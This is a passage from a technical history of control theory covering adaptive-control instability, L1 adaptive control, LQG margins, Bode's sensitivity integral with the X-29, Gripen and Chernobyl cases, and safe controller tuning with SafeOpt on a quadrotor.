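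They still maintained that any persistent disturbance, however small, would eventually cause instability, in a time inversely proportional to the square of its size. That is true of the equations, but the instability can take too long to matter in practice. The 1982 version had applied a constant disturbance of three millionths, and by the calculation above, k_y would need about 25 million years to drift to −17.

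In the journal version of the 1983 report, published under the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) accepted adaptive control where "safety nets" could guarantee stability, for example by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

### Bad data or bad algorithms?

Åström replied in a commentary printed directly after the 1985 paper. He thought the infinite-gain argument missed part of the problem, because the controller adjusted two gains using a signal that could determine only one. With a constant command, any pair satisfying k_r = 0.5 − k_y removes the steady error. The ideal pair (−1, 1.5) lies on that line, but so does (−17, 17.5), which is at the edge of instability. Disturbances push the gains along the line, just as noise moves the estimates in Anderson's example.

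In *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984), Åström had already explored how poor excitation and unmodelled dynamics combine. He summed up his advice as "don't fit a model to bad data". His remedy was a command containing a sine wave slow enough to avoid exciting the unmodelled dynamics and large enough to outweigh the disturbances. If the designer could not choose the command, the controller should monitor its excitation and, when it was poor, either add small test signals or stop adapting.

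Rohrs and his co-authors had anticipated part of this reply. By the usual definition, the command in their first simulation was exciting enough, because it contained a constant and a sine wave. But most of the command's energy was at a frequency where the model was badly wrong. Excitation therefore has to be at low frequencies and strong enough to outweigh everything else. They called excitation part of "a delicate engineering tradeoff" and no panacea.

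Both explanations are correct, since the update law does accumulate without limit and good data does stop the drift. The counterexample is strong evidence against the algorithms as published, because a designer who followed the papers could have built any of these unstable loops, but it is weaker evidence against adaptive control in general. Anderson describes it as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and treats it as one of several failures that engineers can explain and avoid. The two sides were also closer than the argument suggests, since Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) wrote a joint report, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*. A later paper, *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples*, describes an adaptive controller that stabilises the plant and follows a sinusoidal command.

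### What each repair gives up

The constant disturbance of 3 makes it easy to compare the main repairs. Without any of them, k_y passes −17 after about 800 seconds.

| Repair | What happens to k_y | Measured error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation ten times slower | Passes −17 after about 8,000 seconds | Shrinks until the loop is unstable |
| Dead zone of 0.5 | Stops at −2.5 | 0.50 |
| Projection, with a limit at −5 | Stops at −5 | 0.27 |
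| Sigma-modification, with σ = 0.2 | Settles at −1.9 | 0.62 |

Slower adaptation is the simplest remedy and the right one for the MIT rule. In the earlier example, cutting g to a tenth raises the largest safe command from 1.4 to 4.5. But slower adaptation only postpones drift, and it makes the controller take longer to respond when the plant changes. Slow adaptation can also be unstable. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe this instability as a new phenomenon, caused by small unmodelled lags that violate the phase condition in the proofs.

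The adaptation rate is hard to choose. According to Hovakimyan and colleagues, US Air Force and Boeing flight tests in the late 1990s relied on large numbers of random simulations to find the best rate for each flight condition. These aircraft therefore needed a schedule of adaptation rates, although adaptive control was supposed to make gain schedules unnecessary.

A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is below a threshold, because an error that small might be only noise. The controller therefore never corrects errors below the threshold, and the designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances will be to choose it. In this example, a threshold below about 0.086 would be useless, because k_y would reach −17 before the error became that small.

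Projection keeps the parameters inside a set the designer chose in advance. When an update would push them across the boundary, the controller removes the outward part of the change and applies the rest. In the bursting example, holding b̂ between 0.5 and 2 would keep the pole between −10 and −2.5 as long as the ratio was right. But the designer must know beforehand where the right values lie. If the set is too small, the controller can't adapt to a plant that has changed a lot, and if it is too large, it may include unstable settings.

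*Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) assumes that the plant's parameters lie in a known bounded, convex set, and proves that a controller using projection is exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of its starting state dies away at least as fast as a decaying exponential. Noise has a bounded effect, and the loop tolerates some unmodelled dynamics and some change in the plant. The proof does not require persistent excitation.

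Sigma-modification adds a leak to the update law:

dk_y/dt = −e·y − σ·k_y

dk_r/dt = −e·r − σ·k_r

The leak constantly pulls both gains back towards zero, so a small steady push can no longer move them without limit. Its strength, σ, has to be right. On Rohrs's plant, with the command that had caused instability within 20 seconds, Hovakimyan and colleagues found that σ = 0.2 kept the gains bounded but σ = 0.1 did not.

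The leak also acts when nothing is wrong. If the command is constant and the gains have settled, the second equation gives

e = −σ·k_r/r

so the error cannot be zero unless k_r is. For a command of 1 and σ = 0.2, the output settles at 0.95. The gains end up at about k_y = 0.24 and k_r = 0.25, far from the ideal −1 and 1.5, and with them the modelled plant has a time constant of 1.9 seconds instead of a third of a second. The controller has given up most of the speed it was supposed to provide.

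A controller with a leak also behaves differently depending on the size of the command, because adaptation still scales with the square of the command, as in the MIT rule. Hovakimyan and colleagues tuned the leak for a step of 1, then tried steps of 2 and 3 and found very different transients. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so it fades as tracking improves.

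### L1 adaptive control

None of these repairs lets a controller adapt quickly without losing margin. Hovakimyan and colleagues argue that the controller's structure is to blame, because ordinary adaptive controllers are designed to cancel uncertainty at every frequency. A model is accurate only up to some frequency, called the available bandwidth, and trying to cancel uncertainty above that frequency does more harm than good.

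Their alternative, L1 adaptive control, runs a simulated copy of the plant called a state predictor. The controller compares the prediction with the measurement and rapidly updates its estimates. The resulting correction passes through a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, before it reaches the plant. The method is named after the L1 norm, the largest factor by which a system can magnify the peak of its input. The designer uses this norm to check that the filter keeps the loop stable.

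Hovakimyan's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* describes the method's main contribution as decoupling adaptation from robustness. The estimator can run as fast as the computer allows, while the tolerance to delay stays above a fixed minimum. The theory also limits how far the plant can depart from an ideal filtered system, and this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the adaptation rate. On Rohrs's plant, with an adaptation rate of 1,000, both sine-wave commands produced bounded outputs, and the responses to steps of 1, 2 and 3 had the same shape.

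NASA also flew an L1 controller on a remotely piloted jet with a 6.5-foot wingspan, a 5.5 per cent scale model of an airliner. The tests simulated failures in flight, for example by taking over two of the four elevator segments to halve the available pitch control and make the aircraft less stable. The controller had to adapt within two or three seconds, before the aircraft left the range of conditions covered by wind-tunnel data. A conventional system helped stabilise pitch and roll, but only the L1 controller made the aircraft follow the pilot's commands. A safety pilot on the ground could take over at any time.

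Hovakimyan and colleagues count these flights as support for the theory. The flights are good evidence that the complete design could fly, but they do not show that the very fast adaptation made it work, because the design also included a well-chosen filter and a conventional stabiliser.

Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy, Kumpati Narendra and four colleagues disputed the theory behind L1 control in *L1-Adaptive control* (2014). They analysed a simple plant with fully measured states and concluded that adding the L1 filter worsened the bounds on both performance and stability margin compared with a standard adaptive controller. They also argued that very high adaptation rates make the update equation hard to compute reliably and the system less robust to unmodelled dynamics. Hovakimyan's group published a detailed rebuttal arguing that these theoretical claims were wrong.

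Each side is partly right, as a special case used by Hovakimyan and colleagues shows. The plant is 1/(s + 1), and the only unknown is a disturbance at its input, so the whole system is linear. *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014), which Hovakimyan and Åström wrote with Evgeny Kharisov, concedes that it may not be appropriate to call such controllers adaptive. But linearity makes the margins easy to calculate. The table gives the share of a slow disturbance, at 0.1 radians per second, that reaches the output, the delay that would make the loop unstable, and the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop became unstable.

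| Controller | Disturbance let through | Delay tolerated | Gain factor tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adaptive, g = 10 | 1% | 0.10 s | No limit |
| Standard adaptive, g = 100 | 0.1% | 0.010 s | No limit |
| L1, very fast, filter at 1 rad/s | 10% | 1.6 s | 2 |
| L1, very fast, filter at 10 rad/s | 1% | 0.16 s | 1.1 |

Making the standard controller adapt ten times faster cuts the effect of the disturbance to a tenth, but it also cuts the delay the controller can tolerate to a tenth. In the L1 controller, as its designers claim, the adaptation rate no longer sets the tolerance to delay. The filter does, and making it ten times wider has the same two effects. When both controllers let through 1 per cent of the disturbance, the L1 controller tolerates somewhat more delay than the standard one, but it becomes unstable if the plant's gain is about 10 per cent higher than expected. The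 critics are therefore right that the filter reduces robustness to errors in the gain.

Here too, as adaptation becomes infinitely fast, the L1 controller's response to the measured output becomes that of a familiar device, the proportional-integral controller, which adds a correction proportional to the error to one proportional to the accumulated error. An ordinary proportional-integral controller with a gain of 10 lets through the same 1 per cent and tolerates the same delay, and it has no limit on gain.

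With more unknowns, the L1 controller is no longer equivalent to such a simple device, but the designer still has to choose the filter. The stability condition requires a wider filter for a more uncertain plant. In the one-lag case, the condition is met if the bandwidth is more than twice the product of the control effectiveness and the largest possible value of the unknown parameter. Hovakimyan and colleagues acknowledge that widening the filter also raises the gain and reduces tolerance to delay.

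## Limits that no controller can remove, 1978–1989

In both the standard adaptive controller and the L1 controller, better rejection of disturbances meant less tolerance for delay. The same trade-off applies to controllers that never adapt. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that a controller can be optimal for its model and still have almost no stability margin. A decade later Gunter Stein, one of Rohrs's co-authors, used a theorem from 1945 to argue that part of the trade-off remains whatever method the designer uses.

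### Optimal for the model

According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, academic theorists had worked since 1959 on design methods that guaranteed a stable and even optimal controller, provided the model was accurate enough. The best known was linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG. It describes the plant by linear equations with random (Gaussian) noise:

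dx/dt = A·x + B·u + process noise

y = C·x + measurement noise

Here x is the plant's state (a list of the quantities that describe it), u is the command and y is the measurement. The designer chooses weights Q and R, and the controller minimises the long-run average of the quadratic cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises errors and control effort.

The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state by running a copy of the model alongside the plant and correcting it with the measurements. A regulator then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to produce the command. The designer can calculate the two parts separately, and together they are optimal for the model.

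A regulator that can measure the whole state and needs no filter has generous stability margins. Safonov and Athans, building on a 1975 master's thesis by P. K. Wong, showed that the loop stays stable if its gain halves or rises without limit. It also tolerates up to 60 degrees of extra lag, where a full cycle is 360 degrees; this tolerance is called the phase margin. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) still relies on the result for margins at every flight condition that a production design covers.

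But few plants allow the controller to measure everything, and early trials of full LQG control went badly. Safonov and Fan recount a classified design study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing. Doyle's paper, whose full abstract is "There are none," showed that none of the regulator's margins are guaranteed once the design includes a Kalman filter.

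His counterexample has only two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The noise w has intensity σ, the measurement noise v has intensity 1, and the cost is q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The regulator's gains both come out as f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter's gains as d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now suppose that the real command is m times as effective as the model assumes. The filter still assumes m = 1. For the loop to be stable, two of the coefficients that determine its poles have to be positive:

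d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0

The second condition fails as soon as m exceeds 1 + 1/(d·f). Tu (2017), in *no gain margins lqg*, calculates that with d = f = 10,000, a command one part in a million too strong makes the loop unstable. Lower gains help little, because both gains are always above 4, and so a command more than 6.25 per cent too strong always makes the loop unstable. A regulator that measured both states of the same plant would be stable for any m above 2/f. With f = 10,000, it would remain stable even if the command lost 99.9 per cent of its effect.

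The product d·f explains the difference. The filter predicts the effect of each command, so if m is wrong, its prediction is off by an amount proportional to the command. A large f makes the commands large, and a large d makes the filter react strongly to the resulting mismatch. Doyle pointed out that engineers often increased the assumed noise or reduced the penalty on control effort, expecting this to improve sensitivity. In his example, both changes reduce the margin.

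Optimality does not guarantee a stability margin because the cost is an average over the disturbances in the model. The model treats those disturbances as random but fixes m at 1, so the calculation does not penalize a controller that fails at m = 1.01. If removing all of the margin lowers the cost slightly, the optimal design has no margin. The dead-beat controller with the unknown delay failed for the same reason.

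Doyle's plant is unstable without control, but he noted that stable plants can also have vanishing margins under LQG. The problem also occurs in discrete time. In a version of the example in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018), the optimal loop tolerates a gain 2 per cent too low or 0.07 per cent too high, and a phase error of 0.07 degrees.

These are extreme cases, and Doyle concluded only that designers must test the margins of each LQG design. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller designed from an inaccurate model remains stable and close to optimal if the model's error is small enough. How small the error must be depends on the plant, so the result is compatible with Doyle's.

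More data can shrink the error, but a fragile design may need a great deal of it. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) studied a discrete-time relative of Doyle's example in which σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ approaches zero, the optimal cost settles at a constant, so it does not reveal the fragility. But the extra cost from learning the model from N recorded runs grows in proportion to 1/(N·σ^1.5). Cutting σ to a hundredth therefore requires a thousand times as much data to keep the extra cost the same. This holds for any method that turns recorded data into a fixed linear controller, but the proof excludes controllers that keep adapting. It also assumes that the model has the right form. If one coefficient is wrong by ε and the learning procedure never adjusts it, the extra cost is proportional to ε²/σ^1.5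 however much data there is.

Doyle suggested designing the filter as if certain kinds of noise were stronger than they really were. Lee and colleagues confirm that this can restore robustness, though it sacrifices some performance once data is plentiful.

### Sensitivity and Bode's integral

Better design methods can avoid Doyle's extreme cases. Hendrik Bode's theorem, which he published in 1945 for feedback amplifiers, applies to every linear controller. It concerns the sensitivity S, the factor by which feedback shrinks or amplifies a disturbance at each frequency:

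S = 1/(1 + L)

L is the loop gain, the combined effect of controller and plant on a signal that travels once around the loop. Without lag, a larger L lets less of the disturbance through. But L also has a phase. A signal that returns half a cycle late has its sign reversed, so if it returns at half its size, L is −0.5, S is 2, and feedback doubles the disturbance. At L = −1, S is infinite and the loop sustains an oscillation by itself.

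The peak sensitivity, the largest value of S over all frequencies, therefore shows how close the loop comes to instability. If the peak is s, the phase margin is at least 2·arcsin(1/(2s)), and the gain can rise by a factor of at least s/(s − 1) before the loop becomes unstable. A peak of 2 guarantees a phase margin of 29 degrees and a gain factor of 2.

Bode proved that if the plant and controller are stable by themselves, then

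∫ ln|S| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas are equal. If the plant has unstable poles p₁, p₂ and so on, the integral becomes

∫ ln|S| dω = π·(p₁ + p₂ + …)

counting only the real part of each pole. With an unstable plant, the amplification outweighs the reduction even before the designer asks for any performance.

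The proof extends S to complex frequencies. If the loop is stable and L has no unstable poles, ln S is smooth throughout the right half of the complex plane, where the poles of growing disturbances lie, so its integral around the edge of that region is zero. If L falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, the distant part of the edge contributes nothing, so the integral over real frequencies is also zero. At an unstable pole p, L is infinite and S is zero, so ln S is singular and adds π·p to the integral.

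A controller with constant gain on a plant with a single lag reduces disturbances at every frequency. The theorem does not apply to it because L falls too slowly. Real sensors and actuators add further lags, which make L fall fast enough for the theorem to apply.

Reducing a control system's sensitivity at some frequencies raises it at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. In *Respect the Unstable*, the first Bode Prize Lecture, Stein (1989) compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

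In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy use the example of a satellite's reaction wheel, a motor-driven wheel that turns the satellite by changing speed. The plant is stable, and they vary only the bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency at which the controller responds fully.

| Bandwidth relative to the nominal design | Peak sensitivity | Phase margin | Gain factor tolerated |
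|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.34 | 61° | 5.1 |
| 100% | 1.92 | 44° | 2.5 |
| 150% | 3.29 | 26° | 1.6 |

The fastest design rejected slow disturbances better but amplified those between about 1 and 2 radians per second much more. Ruth and colleagues conclude that a satellite may point most accurately with a bandwidth well below the highest that standard margins allow.

### Why the damage cannot be spread thinly

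How much Bode's integral restricts a design depends on the range of frequencies over which amplification can be spread. Some theorists thought the restriction was minor, because that range has no upper limit. Suppose a designer wants to cut disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so amplification at higher frequencies must contribute an equal area of 2.3. If that area is spread evenly between 1 and 1,000 radians per second, disturbances there are amplified by only 0.2 per cent. They are amplified by 29 per cent if it is spread between 1 and 10 radians per second, and tenfold if it is spread between 1 and 2.

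Stein (2003), in the printed version of the lecture, explains why designers cannot achieve the thinnest layer. L has to be small at high frequencies, but a small L amplifies disturbances only if it has the right phase. To spread the amplification thinly, the designer would have to control both the size and the phase of L precisely over the whole range. Nobody can do this above the available bandwidth, because the model no longer describes the hardware there. A designer can make L fall quickly at those frequencies but can control little else, so almost all of the amplification has to occur below them. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, also conclude that designs that spread the amplification widely are rarely practical.

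Available bandwidth depends on the hardware, and no choice of controller can increase it. Stein's simplest example is a person balancing a stick. The unstable pole is p = √(g/l), where g is the acceleration of gravity and l the length of the stick, and a person's available bandwidth Ω is between 10 and 15 radians per second. If sensitivity is constant up to Ω, Bode's integral gives

ln s = π·p/Ω

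With Ω = 12, the sensitivity s is 1.8 for a two-metre stick, 3.2 for a half-metre stick and 4.5 for a 30-centimetre stick. Stein found that sensitivity rises sharply below about 45 centimetres, close to the half-metre limit that Åström derived from the delay in human reactions.

### The X-29

Grumman built the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, for the US government. On a conventional aircraft the tail pushes down to keep the nose level, which wastes lift. The X-29's designers avoided this by letting the lift act ahead of the centre of gravity, which made the aircraft unstable. They wanted only a slight instability at supersonic speed, but the lift acts further forward at lower speeds, where the unstable pole reached 6 radians per second. Without control, any deviation in pitch would double about every 0.12 seconds, as fast as the tilt of a falling stick one foot long.

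Stein estimated the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second, or about six cycles per second. He attributed this limit to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the flight computers. He then assumed a simple shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to W, the limit of good performance, stays at its peak value s up to 40, and is 1 beyond that. The part below W contributes W·(ln s − 1) to Bode's integral, and the flat part contributes (40 − W)·ln s. Their sum must equal π·p, so

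ln s = (π·p + W)/40

The designers wanted good performance up to W = 3. With p = 6, the peak is 1.73, which Stein gives as about 1.75.

| Performance limit W | Available bandwidth | Peak sensitivity | Phase margin guaranteed by the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.60 | 36° |
| 3 | 40 | 1.73 | 34° |
| 10 | 40 | 2.06 | 28° |
| 3 | 70 | 1.37 | 43° |

If W had been raised from 3 to 10, 6 per cent of a slow disturbance, at 0.3 radians per second, would have got through instead of 17 per cent, but the peak would have risen to 2.06. Because of the instability, the peak would still have been 1.60 even if performance had been given up altogether.

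When Stein worked out a controller that could realise a smoothed version of this shape, its largest phase margin was 35 degrees, short of the 45 required by the military standard. Several design teams with modern software had failed to meet the standard, and Stein recalled in the lecture that they had argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong. The aircraft eventually flew on a waiver and completed 374 test flights without incident. The loop gain that engineers measured in flight closely matched Stein's calculation.

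In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (2025), Grauer repeated the analysis at NASA and confirmed Stein's general insights and numbers, but questioned the source of his bandwidth of 40 radians per second. The first structural vibrations in NASA's records are at about 70 radians per second, and Grauer considers the computers' sampling rate sufficient. The peak depends exponentially on the bandwidth, and at 70 radians per second the same formula gives a peak of 1.37, which would almost guarantee the required phase margin.

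Grauer also points out that the peak gives only a lower bound on the phase margin, which can be much larger. In a detailed model of the X-29 at Mach 0.9, with an unstable pole at 5.1, the peak was 2.7. That guarantees a phase margin of only 21 degrees, but the actual margin was 35. Stein's calculation gives a lower bound on the peak sensitivity, and his 35 degrees is the best result for one reasonable shape of the sensitivity curve, so the calculation does not prove that 45 degrees was impossible. The trend he described holds in the models. At low speed, where the unstable pole was only 1.5, the peak was 1.3 and the phase margin was 49 degrees.

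An unstable aircraft also needs a minimum amount of feedback. In the Mach 0.9 model, the loop became unstable if the gain rose by 78 per cent or fell by 54 per cent. Turning the gain down, as the MH-96 did when it detected an oscillation, is therefore not always safe. A pilot could not have flown the X-29 for long without its controller, which had three digital channels and three simpler analogue ones as a backup.

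Stein suggested that available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. For the X-29 it was less than seven times. NASA's X-59, which is meant to fly supersonically with a quieter boom, has since had the same problem. Its engineers could not easily meet the standard margins in some flight conditions and worked out lower ones suited to its mission.

### When the actuators reach their limits

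Bode's integral also assumes that the actuators never saturate. When they do, there is a limit to the errors from which an unstable plant can recover, and a plant with one state shows where it lies:

dx/dt = p·x + u

If the actuator cannot push harder than U, then x keeps growing once it exceeds U/p, because even the strongest correction is too weak. Doubling p halves the range of errors from which the plant can recover.

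A limit on how fast the actuator moves has a similar effect, because it reduces the bandwidth available for large movements, as it did for the X-15's stabilisers. In Stein's simulation of his X-29 controller, small commands produced stable responses that overshot by about 100 per cent. Larger commands made the control surfaces move at their top speed, and a slight further increase sent the aircraft out of control.

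On 2 February 1989, a prototype of Saab's JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed while landing on one of its first test flights. The pilot had only minor injuries. Stein describes the Gripen's instability as about half as severe as the X-29's. The control hardware had apparently worked, but an unstable oscillation involving saturated actuators caused the crash. Saab redesigned the control software.

Stein warned in 1989 that a redesign could bring only limited improvement. To stay stable during large movements, the controller has to assume a lower available bandwidth, and by Bode's integral this raises the peak sensitivity. With p = 3 and W = 3, for example, halving the bandwidth from 40 to 20 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.86. A second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. Another redesign succeeded, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996.

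Stein's last case was the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded on 26 April 1986. He took the facts from a 1986 seminar by Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory and described the control interpretation as his own. In the reactor, more steam in the cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Other effects kept the reactor stable at its normal output of 3,200 megawatts of heat, but it was unstable at low power, and the rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts.

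In Stein's account, the operators were preparing an electrical test at about 700 megawatts when one of them forgot to switch on the automatic power control. Power fell to 30 megawatts. They raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Too much cooling water then suppressed the steam and weakened the reaction further, so they withdrew more rods, until only six to eight remained in the reactor, although the rules required at least 30. They also disabled two sets of circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically.

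When the test began, the amount of steam rose, and the controller drove in all three available banks of rods at top speed. This was too little and too slow to stop power from reaching an estimated 300,000 megawatts, about 100 times the reactor's rated output. From the final rise in power, Stein estimated an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2 radians per second, equivalent to that of a stick about three metres long balanced upright.

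A person can easily balance a stick of that length, so the instability was not unusually fast. The reactor was lost because its controls were weak and slow, so Chernobyl illustrates the limit on recovery much better than it illustrates Bode's integral. Stein also criticised the designers for relying on written rules that the operators could ignore. He thought an automatic shutdown could have saved the plant even late in the sequence.

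### What the theorem covers

In its original form, Bode's integral applies to a stable linear loop with one input, one output and properties that do not change over time. L must also fall fast enough at high frequencies. *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) collects extensions to systems with several inputs and outputs, digital controllers and some nonlinear systems. Wan, Hovakimyan and Li (2018) derived similar integrals for feedback over limited communication channels. Each extension needed its own proof, so the theorem cannot be assumed to hold for trained AI models.

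Emami-Naeini and de Roover show that for systems with several inputs and outputs, the constraint applies to the determinant of the sensitivity matrix. The determinant combines all the channels, so a designer can also reduce sensitivity in one channel by accepting amplification in another.

Plants that first respond in the wrong direction are harder to control than Bode's integral suggests. In the corresponding integral for these plants, high frequencies have very little weight, so spreading the amplification over them would not help even with unlimited bandwidth. Seron and colleagues give the example of estimating the angle of a pendulum balanced on a moving carriage from the carriage's position alone. The peak sensitivity of any such estimate is at least about 100. They recommend measuring the angle directly, since improving the estimator cannot remove this limit.

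The original theorem does not cover nonlinear and adaptive controllers, because their response to a disturbance depends on its size and on what happened before, so they have no single sensitivity at each frequency. If the main disturbance moves from one frequency to another, an adaptive controller, unlike a fixed one, can move the reduction with it and shift the amplification to frequencies with little disturbance. But whenever its settings are nearly constant, it behaves like a fixed controller, and if that controller is linear, Bode's integral applies again. The hardware's available bandwidth is the same whether the controller is fixed or adaptive. *Bode's Integral Theorem and Flight Control*, by Lavretsky and Wise, addresses Stein's X-29 problem using a fixed controller that shapes the sensitivity, with an adaptive part added to it.

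Adaptation also complicates the backup channels that unstable aircraft need. These channels are parallel computers that detect a fault by comparing their outputs. Stein pointed out that if each computer adapts to its own noisy measurements, their settings drift apart, and the differences will eventually exceed any threshold for disagreement. Engineers can make the channels share identical data, but then the links between them must also be extremely reliable.

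The limit on recovery applies to any controller, linear or nonlinear. Once x exceeds U/p in the example above, it keeps growing because even the actuator's largest push is too weak to stop it.

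## Improving a controller while constraints hold

Few controllers initially perform close to what the hardware allows, because engineers rarely know the plant well enough to design one that does. Data from the running plant can help them improve the controller, but each new setting has to keep the loop stable the first time they try it. Researchers found in the 1990s that this is difficult because a model that is accurate under one controller can be badly misleading under the next, as Anderson recounts in his 2005 review.

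### Models that suit only the current controller

Compare two plants, one of which has an extra lag of a tenth of a second:

1/(s + 1) and 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1))

With a feedback gain of 1, both plants' outputs settle at 0.5 after a unit step in the command and never differ by more than about 0.06. An engineer with noisy measurements could easily mistake one plant for the other. With a gain of 100, the single-lag plant reaches its final value in about a twentieth of a second without overshooting, while the plant with the extra lag overshoots by 58 per cent and oscillates about five times a second.

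Two models can also respond very differently without feedback but almost identically with it. After a step input, the output of 1/s keeps rising, whereas that of 1/(s + 1) levels off, yet with a feedback gain of 100 their closed loops are almost identical. Engineers therefore need to know which controller a model will be used with before they can judge its accuracy.

With one more lag of the same size, the plant is 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)²) and the feedback loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 24, although the single-lag model predicts a stable loop at any gain.

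Anderson and his colleagues named one remedy after windsurfing, because a beginner starts with gentle manoeuvres and tries sharper ones as skill improves. The engineer starts with a slow controller that is almost certainly stable, fits a model to data recorded while it runs, and uses the model to design a slightly faster controller. After each step the engineer compares the real response with the predicted one and refits the model if they differ. The process stops when the engineer can no longer certify from the data that the next controller will be safe.

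A standard test can support that decision. At each frequency, the engineer multiplies the model's relative error by the size of the closed-loop response that the new gain would produce. If the product stays below 1 at every frequency, the new loop will be stable. For example, the engineer might use the single-lag model for the three-lag plant and double the gain each time. The largest product is 0.91 at a gain of 16 and would be 1.05 at 32, so the engineer stops at 16 or finds a better model before raising the gain further. Stopping at 16 gives up the gains between 16 and 24, which would also have been stable, though with a shrinking margin.

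In practice the engineer also has to estimate the model's error from data, and data from a slow loop contain little information about high frequencies. The engineer therefore changes the controller in small steps, so that the frequencies that matter to the next controller are close to those already covered by data from the current one.

Switching designs have the same problem, but more severely. A supervising program holds a list of models, each paired with a controller, and switches to the controller whose model has best predicted recent measurements. If the present gain is 1, the single-lag model may predict them as well as the true three-lag model does. The controller paired with the single-lag model might have a gain of 100, which on the three-lag plant would produce an oscillation that grows tenfold in about 0.6 seconds. The program would soon detect the errors and switch again, but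 a real plant might fail before then.

Safe switching adds the condition that the program may switch only if the data already collected show that the new controller will stabilise the plant. The program therefore switches less often. When the plant's signals vary little and the data rule out very little, it can keep a mediocre controller for a long time.

### When caution prevents learning

Both remedies depend on informative data, and the controller's own actions determine how informative the data are. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum analysed this problem in 1960 and called it dual control. An action steers the plant and also produces information about it, but the best action for steering may produce hardly any information.

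Suppose a plant obeys

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u + w

where x is the error, u is the command and w is noise with a variance of 1. The controller does not know b. Its estimate is b̂, with a variance of P. The expected squared error after the next step is

(x + b̂·u)² + P·u² + 1

The term P·u² penalises acting on an uncertain estimate. The command −b̂·x/(b̂² + P) minimises the whole expression, and it shrinks as P grows. The table shows the results for x = 1, b̂ = 1 and P = 9.

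| Command | Expected squared error after one step | Variance of the estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −1, treating the estimate as exact | 10 | 0.9 |
| −0.1, the best for this step | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 9 |

The cautious command is much safer for this step, but the controller learns almost nothing from it and will be nearly as cautious at the next one. If b also drifts, uncertainty can grow as fast as the controller reduces it, and the controller practically stops acting. The bold command incurs five times the loss now but removes nine-tenths of the variance.

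Feldbaum's optimal controller considers both how its actions will affect the plant and what they will reveal about it, over the whole future. It must therefore treat its own uncertainty as part of the state. With ten unknown parameters, that adds ten estimates and 55 variances and covariances, far too many for an exact calculation, so engineers usually add experiments to a controller that either acts cautiously or treats its estimates as exact. Choosing experiments that do not damage the plant remains difficult.

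### Safe experiments on a quadrotor

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, chooses such experiments for a controller with a few adjustable settings. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results of earlier trials, so it doesn't need a model of the plant. The Gaussian process gives an expected result and a standard deviation for every untried setting, on the assumption that similar settings produce similar results.

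The original version defined safety as a minimum level of performance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to any number of separate safety measurements, each of which must stay above zero. The engineer supplies at least one safe setting, which may perform poorly. After each trial, the algorithm calculates a pessimistic bound on every safety measurement and extends the safe region to neighbouring settings where even the pessimistic value stays above zero. For example, if a measurement is at least 0.2 at one setting and can change by at most 2 per unit, every setting within 0.1 is safe.

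Inside that region, the algorithm considers only settings that might be the best and settings whose trial might enlarge the region. It tests the most uncertain of these. At first, it mostly explores the edges. Once the safety measurements there approach zero, it spends more trials on the promising settings.

The accompanying theorem guarantees, with a probability the engineer chooses, that no trial breaks a constraint and that the algorithm eventually gets within a small distance of the best safely reachable result. A better setting that lies beyond a band of unsafe ones is not safely reachable, so the algorithm will never find it.

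Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which had to move one metre sideways within a five-second trial. They began with a poorly performing linear controller with two gains. They deliberately let the algorithm choose from a range that included gains certain to cause a crash. The only constraint was that performance must not fall far below that of the initial controller. In 30 trials the algorithm found a fast, smooth response and never tested an unsafe pair of gains.

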